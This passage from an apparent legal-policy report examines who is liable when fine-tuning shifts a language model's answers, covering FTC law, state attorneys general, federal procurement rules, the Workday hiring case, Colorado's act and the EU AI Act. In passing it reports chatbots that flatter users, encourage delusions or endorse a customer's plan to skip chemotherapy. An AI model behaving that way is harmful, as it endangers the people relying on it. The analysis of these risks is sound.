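If the shop's chatbot tells a customer that collagen powder will cure arthritis, the shop has in effect advertised the powder with a health claim. The FTC would have to prove that the chatbot said this, that a reasonable customer would take it to mean the powder cures arthritis, and that the claim was false or lacked adequate scientific evidence. The agency presumes that health claims are material, and it would not need to prove drift or even know that the shop had fine-tuned the model. A saved conversation could provide much of the evidence. Consumer law is strongest in cases like this because the harm comes from a false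 statement about something on sale.

The FTC would have a harder case if the chatbot supported a customer's plan to skip chemotherapy without mentioning a product. It would then probably have to argue unfairness. A significant risk of serious harm to a few people can count as substantial injury. The shop would say that customers could have asked a doctor, and the FTC could answer that a frightened or deluded customer is the least likely to do so. The last condition weighs the harm against the benefits. The FTC would have a good argument there if the vendor model had answered shoppers' questions just as well and resisted dangerous plans more firmly, since fine-tuning would then have added risk for little benefit.

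Someone must first notice. Suppose the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and goes along with a dangerous medical plan in five of them. A manager who reads 100 conversations at random has about a 5% chance of seeing even one of the five:

1 − (1 − 5/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Asking the chatbot directly about such plans would be far quicker, but Section 5 does not tell the shop to do it.

State attorneys general have asked for this kind of testing. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) describes their letter to AI companies about models that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for safety tests, recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings, named executives with responsibility for the problem, and independent audits. The signatories came from states as politically different as Massachusetts and West Virginia, according to the Iowa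 Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*. But the letter isn't binding, and it went to the companies that make the models, not to firms that retrain them.

### Missouri's letters to four AI companies

Officials have already used consumer-protection powers against alleged political bias, though not against drift. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on July 9, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Missouri Attorney General sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta*). Someone had asked the companies' chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last, despite his support for Israel.

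Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5. He argued that the companies advertised neutral facts but delivered slanted ones. He demanded records of how they selected and curated inputs, and an explanation of whether they trained their systems to treat political viewpoints differently. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observes that the request for "all documents" on suppressing or down-ranking any input could cover almost everything a company writes down about training a model.

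The evidence of deception was weak because a ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion, and one answer to one question reveals little about a model whose answers vary from run to run. No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE.

A demand for documents could still expose drift if a firm had kept its training examples and the model's answers from before and after customisation. But Bailey's office learned of the rankings because anyone can question a public chatbot, whereas outsiders can't question an employer's internal assistant or CV screener. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* reported a new, wide-ranging multi-state investigation, so state attorneys general are still focusing on the large vendors.

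### The FTC's policy statement

The federal government has tried to turn the same idea into national policy. An executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The deadline passed in March 2026, and the agency released a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1 after approving it by two votes to none (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on July 31, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would bind nobody directly, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026).

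The draft argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems will pursue the user's objectives as accurately as the technology allows. It concludes that a company deceives its users if it secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal. The draft's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct supposed "historical injustices".

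Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write, so a company may sell a model with any politics it likes if it doesn't suggest otherwise. That condition is hard to meet under the draft, which treats the way companies market AI in general as an implied promise of objectivity. A company would need a disclosure clear enough to change what users expect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

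Moriarty doubts that the implied-promise argument would succeed. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, FTC staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat silence alone as deception because that theory would have had almost no limits. It held the company liable for unfairness instead. The 2026 draft contains no unfairness argument. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers say about their products and concluded that the FTC may lack a workable basis for such cases.

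The draft also fits drift poorly because the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, and says hallucinations alone do not violate Section 5. A tool vendor that trains its model on HR answers and accidentally changes the model's answers on policing has pursued no hidden goal. The draft would apply more readily to the model's answers on pay gaps, where the vendor intended the change.

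That gives firms an incentive not to test. If a vendor runs a value test, finds a slant and keeps selling the model without disclosing it, the vendor can no longer call the slant an accident. That excuse remains available to a vendor that never tests, at least under this theory, unless it has advertised neutrality without evidence.

Arnold & Porter still see a risk for companies that fine-tune, because any apparent ideological bias could prompt an inquiry, and the draft doesn't explain how disclosure should work when a customer has changed the model. The law firm also reads the draft as requiring disclosures that change what people, such as employees, expect when a company uses AI on them. On that reading, our employer might have to tell staff that its assistant reflects the company's own view, but it could hardly warn them about drift it hadn't found.

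The draft's argument against state law is weak. Its main example is Colorado's revised act, which it argues may lead a developer who fears liability for a customer's discriminatory decisions to quietly alter the model. But as Moriarty explains, a company can obey both the Colorado act and federal law by disclosing what it has done. The FTC can then argue only that state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law, a doctrine that its own chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called "incoherent". For now, the draft seems unlikely to displace Colorado's notice and record requirements.

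### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

One federal rule directly addresses a model's politics. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-26-04, gives agencies guidance on applying them.

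The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

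Only the truth-seeking principle clearly covers accidental drift. If fine-tuning made an agency's model more likely to accept false medical claims, its answers would be untruthful even if nobody had intended that. An accidental shift to the left or right is harder to fit under the neutrality principle, because "manipulate" and "intentionally" both suggest a purpose.

Agencies apply the rule by requesting documents. They must request some in every purchase and may request others if the planned use justifies it.

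| What an agency requests from the vendor | Required? | What it could reveal about drift |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Yes | Nothing |
| Model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test scores) | Yes | The model before customisation, in most cases |
| User guides and tutorials | Yes | Nothing |
| A channel for users' feedback | Yes | Complaints about slanted answers |
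| Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics | If the agency wants them | The leaning of the version tested |
| Controls added by a vendor that didn't develop the model, including fine-tuning | If the agency wants them | That a change took place, but not its effect |

An integrator could fine-tune a model for an agency and still meet the minimum request by handing over the original developer's model card, which describes the model before fine-tuning. The last two rows together could reveal the problem if the agency asks for both and the bias tests cover the fine-tuned version. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

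The memo is vaguer about changes after the purchase. A footnote says agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI components. The memo still covers a purchased model after the agency fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it, but doesn't tell the agency to test the result. It does say that agencies that develop their own models should document how they evaluated them and whether they repeat the evaluation. It is unclear whether training a purchased model on fifty examples counts as developing one.

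Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Such reports could uncover a blatant case, but a user who sees one answer about policing cannot tell what the vendor model would have written. If the agency finds a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

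The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing contracts for the whole government, has drafted its own clause. The first version, published in March, would have turned the two principles into contract terms (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026; Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). A June redraft added a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to parts of the clause, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

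GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Regardless of the clause, M-26-04 requires agencies to put terms on the principles into every new contract for a language model.

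None of this binds a private employer or lender. The memo does not cover even a federal contractor's AI when its use is incidental to the contractor's own administration, so a defence company's HR assistant would normally be exempt. If agencies regularly ask for paired-prompt tests, however, vendors will have results for their unmodified models, and a private employer could request those as a baseline.

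### Political belief as a protected characteristic

Federal law doesn't protect political opinion in private employment, but many state and local laws do. In a 2012 survey, the law professor Eugene Volokh estimated that about half of Americans live in places that give private employees' speech or political activity some protection. These laws differ greatly in what they cover, so whether one protects the gun-rights volunteer from the earlier examples depends on its wording.

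The District of Columbia bans employment discrimination based on political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a political party. This protects a volunteer for the Republican Party but may not protect a volunteer for a gun-rights group. New York State forbids employers to refuse to hire people because of lawful political activities in their own time, but counts only running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or advocacy group. The gun-rights volunteer would be protected for collecting donations, but apparently not for handing out leaflets about gun laws. Seattle protects "political ideology", including beliefs about government that are not part of any party's programme, so it would probably cover both fundraising and leafleting. California forbids employers to control their employees' politics through workplace rules or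 threats of dismissal.

Proof would be difficult under most of these laws. Under New York's, a claimant must show that the employer acted because of the political activity, and an employer could say it neither knew nor cared about the activity. The District's law is more promising because it also bans practices with a discriminatory effect. If a screening model that had drifted rejected party volunteers far more often than similar applicants, the volunteers could bring a claim without proving intent. They would need figures to show the disparity, though, and employers don't normally record applicants' parties. None of these four laws requires an audit.

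The EU Charter's ban on discrimination by political opinion does not generally bind private employers, so protection depends largely on national law. France's labour code, for instance, bars employers from excluding someone from recruitment, directly or indirectly, because of their political opinions, but applicants have to discover any discrimination themselves.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical belief. A philosophical belief qualifies under a test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) if it meets five conditions:

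1. The person genuinely holds it.
2. It is a belief, not just an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life.
4. It is cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

Nicholson's belief in man-made climate change qualified for protection, and in 2018 a tribunal accepted that a belief in Scottish independence did too. Support for a party alone is less likely to qualify. A British employer could face a claim if its CV model marked down environmental campaigners. Direct discrimination in Britain requires no hostile motive, so the employer couldn't defend itself by showing that the drift was accidental. The courts have yet to decide a case like this.

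British public bodies come close to having a duty to test their software for bias. The Equality Act requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never satisfied itself that its facial-recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. The duty also covers belief, so a council that fine-tuned a CV ranker would be wise to check how it treats applicants with different beliefs. Private employers do not have this duty.

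Northern Ireland's fair-employment law bans discrimination by religious belief or political opinion, and it does require regular monitoring. Employers with more than ten full-time staff must record whether employees and applicants come from the Protestant or Catholic community, send the figures to the Equality Commission each year, and review their practices at least every three years. This outcome audit has a better chance of detecting a political slant than New York's, because politics overlaps with community background in Northern Ireland far more than it does with sex in New York.

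It could still miss one. Suppose 1,000 Catholics and 1,000 Protestants apply, and a model selects 30% of each group. After fine-tuning, the model rejects everyone who mentions volunteering for a united Ireland, as one in ten of the Catholics and none of the Protestants do. It now selects 270 Catholics and 300 Protestants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. The significance test from the section on hiring audits gives a *z* of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so even a large employer could attribute the gap to chance, although 30 people had lost an interview because of their politics.

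### Can a government require neutrality?

A US rule requiring private models to be politically neutral would face a serious First Amendment objection. The government may not normally prefer some viewpoints to others, and to enforce neutrality it would have to decide which answers on abortion or policing are balanced. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state may correct a private company's selection of speech to achieve a better balance.

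Groups with very different politics have made this objection to the FTC's draft. The digital-rights organisation EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would end up deciding which outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make matters worse. *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by the pro-business legal foundation WLF, urged the agency to withdraw the draft. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements. That answer is good when a firm has advertised neutrality, but much weaker when the FTC has only inferred the promise, because the firm could then avoid liability only by changing its model's answers or attaching the government's description to them.

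Threats can be unlawful too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor quoted in Platformer, applies this to Missouri's letters, arguing that an attorney general may not use the power to enforce consumer law to change how a chatbot ranks a president. Evelyn Douek, another law professor, adds that companies may give in anyway because they would rather appease officials than fight them.

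It is less certain that a model's output is anybody's speech. FIRE treats AI as a medium through which engineers and users express themselves. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against its maker, Character Technologies. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the judgement to an AI model. Such a choice is even harder to claim when the model has drifted. A firm could defend a deliberately conservative or progressive assistant as its message, but it disclaims that message if it says the slant was an accident. Its best remaining argument would rest on readers' right to receive information without the government filtering it.

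Hiring and lending rules have a firmer basis, because rejecting an applicant is conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a law about speech. A law against rejecting applicants because they volunteered for gun-rights groups works the same way. It concerns only who gets an interview, so the employer can still campaign for gun control, and the law does not regulate the model's opinions. Employers with a political purpose need an exception, such as the one in the District of Columbia's law, which lets political organisations hire people who share their views.

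This reply covers our employer's CV ranking but not everything its model produces. When an employee asks the assistant whether a pay gap is worth reporting, the answer is advice, and a rule prescribing its political balance would face the full First Amendment objection. The same distinction applies to testing rules. A state could probably require an employer to check whether paired CVs get equal scores, just as it can require records of selection rates. It would have more trouble requiring the employer to publish its model's positions on policing. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because that part probably compelled the companies to speak on contested subjects.

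## Who is responsible, the model vendor or the deploying firm?

The deploying firm is usually liable for unlawful decisions that a drifted model helps it make, whoever caused the drift. A tool vendor that screens applicants for employers may also be liable if the theory in a pending case against the software company Workday holds. The model vendor faces the least legal risk, although it is often well placed to measure the drift. No company in the chain is liable if the decision breaks no law, for example when gun-rights volunteers lose interviews because of drift in a state that doesn't protect them.

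### Cause, detection and liability

One company may have caused a shift, another may have been able to detect it, and a third may be liable for it. In the running HR example, responsibility depends on who does the fine-tuning.

| | Employer fine-tunes the model itself | Tool vendor fine-tunes it and sells a CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the shift? | The employer | The tool vendor |
| Who could compare the models before and after? | The employer, and the model vendor if it hosts the training | The tool vendor, and the model vendor if it hosts the training |
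| Who answers for unlawful discrimination in the US? | The employer | The employer, and possibly the tool vendor |
| Who needs the New York City audit? | The employer | The employer |
| Who is the "developer" in Colorado from 2027? | Probably nobody | The tool vendor |
| Who is the "provider" of the hiring system in the EU? | The employer | The tool vendor |

An employer that trains a model on fifty of its own answers chose the answers and ordered the training, so it is the obvious cause of any drift. The choice of model also matters, since the same HR answers shifted GPT-4.1 much further than Gemma-3 12B, although the training settings differed. A vendor whose model drifts easily has contributed to the drift, even if it never saw the HR answers.

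This employer can test both the original and customised models, as long as the model vendor still offers the original. An employer that buys a finished screening tool has no earlier version to test, but the tool's vendor does. The model vendor may also have both versions but not know that the customised one is now used to rank accountants.

### Employers and lenders answer for their tools

US discrimination law imposes its duties mainly on employers, and buying a tool does not transfer them. Judge Rita Lin explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer's advice that employers should vet even vendors that advertise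 their products as free of bias. The EEOC withdrew its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, but employers' liability comes from the statutes, which have not changed.

An employer cannot defend against a disparate-impact claim by showing that it did not know about the drift, because such a claim does not require intent. Colorado's new act also provides that using automated technology does not excuse or justify a violation of discrimination law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

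Lenders are in much the same position. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act puts its duties on the creditor, so a bank that bought a model for grading business plans from a vendor would still have to give refused applicants the true reasons. Bank regulators' guidance also leaves the evaluation of vendor products to the bank.

New York City's Local Law 144 likewise makes the employer or employment agency responsible for having an audit, though a tool vendor may commission it and share the results with its customers. If the vendor did the fine-tuning, the employer has the legal duty but not the baseline. An employer that did its own fine-tuning does have the baseline, but the audit doesn't require it.

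### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*.

Mobley's suit against Workday depends on the phrase "any agent", which Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination include in their definitions of an employer. Judge Lin held in July 2024 that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because Workday's software seemed to recommend some candidates and reject others, not just mechanically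 apply an employer's criteria. She found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to people.

At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. So unless the vendor counts as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

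Drift is a harder case because the vendor doesn't know about it either. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because even awareness of a harmful effect does not amount to intent. She also dismissed a claim that Workday aided and abetted discrimination under California law, partly because Mobley had not alleged that it knew of any employer's violation. A vendor that never tested its retrained screener would have the same defences to both claims. Only the disparate-impact claims survived, and they require harm to a protected group.

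In May 2025, Judge Lin let people aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a nationwide group, for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Two months later, Lin expanded the case to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. In January 2026, Workday argued that the age statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact protection. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive notes, but the California court has not.

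On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools at its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). That reasoning covers applicants who live and applied for jobs outside California. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Drift might lead to unlawful discrimination in this way, since training a model on one firm's idea of commitment could plausibly change how it treats career breaks.

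According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability on November 10. It also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

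### Why customisation protects the vendor

Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. This argument matters a great deal for fine-tuned tools. Judge Lin rejected a similar argument in 2024 because Mobley had plausibly alleged that a common component discriminated despite the variations between customers, but at that stage she only had to decide whether the allegation was plausible.

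If a tool vendor retrains one screening model on its own HR answers and sells it to hundreds of employers, they all share the same retrained model, and rejected applicants can try to sue together. If each employer fine-tunes its own copy, the drift differs between copies, and applicants would probably have to sue the employers one at a time, with far less data for each case. A vendor that lets customers do their own fine-tuning therefore reduces its legal exposure, and it also can't see some of the results.

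The case also shows that outsiders may learn little from a vendor that does test. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make it hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A tool vendor could find drift in such a test without any applicant, and perhaps any customer, finding out. Employers that want the results would be wise to ask for them in the contract.

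### Could a model vendor be an agent?

Judge Lin gave two examples of software companies that are not agents. An employer might use a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over forty, or send rejections by email. Neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider takes part in choosing whom to hire.

A language model that ranks accountants' CVs supplies its own criteria for a good accountant, whereas a spreadsheet applies a rule that the employer wrote. If function were all that mattered, OpenAI or Google might look more like Workday than like an email provider.

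However, agency also requires a relationship between the employer and the vendor. Chang, who defends the theory in *Mobley*, takes its elements from the common law. The employer must indicate that it wants the vendor to act on its behalf and under its control, and the vendor must agree or do the work. Workday sells applicant screening, so its customers plainly want it to screen applicants. A general-purpose model vendor sells access to a model with many uses, and may not know whether a customer is using it to rank CVs.

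The control element is hard to satisfy even in Workday's case, because employers cannot inspect its decision rules. Chang argues that a right of control is enough, and that employers have one because they can end the contract, reconfigure the features, audit the outputs and override individual decisions. An employer that fine-tunes a model has more control, since it also chose what the model learned. This makes the control element easier to satisfy but weakens the claim that the employer handed its judgement to someone else.

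For open-weight models, Chang concludes that the publisher is not an agent, because the employer runs the model itself and has delegated nothing to the publisher. He also cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement about a real person and realised within about an hour and a half that it was false. In Chang's view, the user remained the decision-maker. The comparison is loose because the case did not involve ranking job applicants, and it does not settle who is responsible when a fine-tuned model runs on the vendor's own servers and in practice determines who gets an interview.

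Under present law, OpenAI would very probably not be the agent of an employer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on HR answers. A model vendor would be at greater risk if it sold a hiring product or helped to configure one. The tool vendor in our second scenario is a plausible agent, but that depends on what recruiters do with the ranking. Chang would treat a recommendation that recruiters almost never override like an automatic rejection. The evidence of how often recruiters override recommendations is in the employers' records.

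The theory's legal footing is uncertain, and no appeals court appears to have applied it to an AI vendor. Chang argues that the EEOC's change of policy can't undermine the theory because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute, not on the agency's guidance. He also cites the plaintiffs' latest complaint and California's 2025 employment rules, which define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. He describes the complaint, the rules and Judge Lin's order as the work of three independent drafters. But California finalised its rules after the order, in very similar language, and the plaintiffs wrote their complaint to fit it, so the rules and the complaint add less support than he suggests.

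In January 2026, applicants tried another route by suing Eightfold AI, which recommends candidates to recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law regulates companies that compile reports about people and lets those people see and dispute the reports. Chang thinks the applicants' lawyers avoided the agency theory because Eightfold does not reject anyone itself. If the suit succeeds, applicants could at least see the report a screening company's system produced about them, though not whether last year's version would have produced the same one.

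### How Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 is more explicit about the chain. A deployer is anyone doing business in Colorado who deploys technology that materially influences a consequential decision. A developer is a person doing business there who does one of three things:

1. develops or sells such a technology;
2. develops a component that is designed, marketed or contracted for use in one;
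3. deliberately modifies another technology so that it becomes one.

An employer that turns a general-purpose model into a CV ranker seems to fit the third description, but the exception for systems built for internal use makes it only a deployer. The act also excludes a component's maker if someone else built the component into a hiring system without the maker's actual knowledge, so the model vendor is probably not a developer either. If so, no company has to provide the documents and update notices that the act requires from developers.

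A tool vendor that sells a screener is clearly a developer. Suppose an employer buys the screener and retrains it on fifty of its own answers. Byte Back explains that the act releases an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the system and changes its intended use. Retraining the screener doesn't change its intended use, so the vendor remains the developer of a model whose values it no longer controls.

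When someone sues for discrimination under state law, the act requires the court to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their part in the violation. If a rejected applicant won $100,000 and the court found the employer 80% at fault, the employer would owe $80,000 and the tool vendor $20,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the full sum from either company, but it preserves any that existing law provides. Where existing law provides none, an applicant might never recover a bankrupt vendor's share.

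Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* summarises the rule as making the developer liable if the deployer used the system as intended and the results were discriminatory. The statute is narrower, making a developer liable "only to the extent that" the deployer used the system in an intended, documented or contracted way and the system materially influenced the decision. Even when these conditions are met, the court must still decide how much of the fault was the developer's. A tool vendor could also forbid unapproved retraining in its contract, then argue that a customer who retrained the model anyway was not using it as contracted.

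To divide fault for drift, a court would need to know which round of training caused it. An expert could run the same CVs through the vendor model, the tool vendor's screener and the employer's retrained copy. If the impact ratio were 0.95 for the first, 0.90 for the second and 0.63 for the third, most of the harm would come from the employer's fifty answers. The act doesn't require anyone to keep the old models, and without them the expert could only guess at the cause.

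The Colorado General Assembly made void any clause between a developer and a deployer that shields either from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Insurance is still allowed, and the ban doesn't protect a deployer that used the system in an unintended way if the developer had met its documentation duties. Chang's approach instead relies on negotiated indemnities to move the cost between vendor and employer. Colorado's rule gives each company a stronger reason to test its own work, because neither can shift its liability to the other. Employers with little bargaining power probably benefit most from the rule.

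### When an EU customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines when a customer takes over the provider's role, which carries most of the duties for hiring and credit systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that fine-tunes a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs becomes a provider by changing the assistant's purpose.

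Colorado exempts the employer from a developer's duties because the employer built the ranker for its own use, while the EU gives the same employer all of a provider's duties.

An employer that buys a finished screener and retrains it takes over responsibility from the vendor only if the modification is substantial. That can depend on whether retraining has affected compliance, which the employer can hardly tell without testing the result, so the rule works badly when drift goes unnoticed. An employer that doesn't test can sincerely believe that it is still just a deployer, and the vendor can believe that its product is unchanged.

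When the customer takes over the provider's role, the original provider must supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access, unless it clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. An employer could use that agreement to secure continued access to the vendor model as a baseline, but would have to ask for this itself because the article doesn't mention baselines.

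### One third of the original training

The EU places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including documenting how they trained the models and giving information about them to the companies that build on them. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

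Fine-tuning doesn't come near that threshold. Suppose a firm trains a model on 200 examples of 250 tokens each and passes over them four times:

200 × 250 × 4 = 200,000 tokens

Computing power rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens when the model stays the same. If the vendor trained the original on 10 trillion tokens, the firm's share is

200,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000002

or two hundred-millionths. The firm would have to repeat the exercise about 17 million times to reach one third.

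Customers often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²³ operations. The Commission generally treats models trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on our 200,000 tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is still about 280,000 times higher.

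The threshold is not a reliable sign of drift, though it may be a sensible way to decide who should write technical documentation. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's answers on a wide range of subjects with 200 examples or fewer. After such a change, the model vendor must still document the original model, but these rules don't require anyone to document the customised one. Only the duties for high-risk uses could fill that gap, and they don't apply to our employer's staff assistant unless someone uses it to make decisions about people at work.

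### What vendors promise and what they screen

The model vendors' standard terms leave most of the remaining risk with the customer. In the versions in force in late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all prohibited customers from automating consequential decisions in fields such as employment without human oversight. Anthropic required a qualified person to review a list of high-risk uses that included employment, but had limited this requirement to products whose output goes to consumers. An employer that lets a ranking alone decide who gets an interview may therefore breach its contract. The breach would also help the vendor argue that nobody had delegated hiring to it.

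None of the four vendors promised that a model's answers would be accurate or that its political leanings would stay the same after fine-tuning. Their indemnities (promises to cover a customer's legal costs) dealt mainly with intellectual property, not discrimination. OpenAI's indemnity excluded claims arising from a customer's own fine-tuning, and its terms made customers cover claims about the applications they built. Vendors often revise these terms and negotiate different ones with large customers, so a firm needs to check the version it signed.

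Vendors that host fine-tuning inspect it. OpenAI screens the training examples, then tests the finished model on safety categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, it blocks the model. Microsoft also checks both the data and the finished model for harmful content. These checks are meant to stop customers from training dangerous models, so they would not flag fifty polite answers about pronouns and pay audits.

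OpenAI's categories have included praise for ideologies that its policies prohibit, but a model can move some way to the left without endorsing one. The check measures the finished model against a fixed limit, so a model can move a long way and still pass. To compare the finished model with the original, the vendor would need only a different set of questions and the original's answers, and it already has the means to produce both.

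### Who should have to test?

One argument for making model vendors test is that they have the baseline model and the tools to do it. Once GPT-4.1 shuts down, only OpenAI will be able to run it. A basic check takes little computation, since the forced-choice test that Graham and colleagues used needs only 318 one-letter replies. A vendor could prepare this test once and run it on every model its customers train. It would also see patterns that no single customer can. If three hundred firms trained on HR material and nearly all the resulting models shifted in the same direction, the vendor could warn the next firm before it started training.

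Software companies are likely to object that such duties would cripple the industry. Chang answers the same objection to agent liability by arguing that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under that liability for decades. This argument works well for tool vendors, who know that they are screening applicants, but less well for a model vendor, which often has no idea what a customer's model is for.

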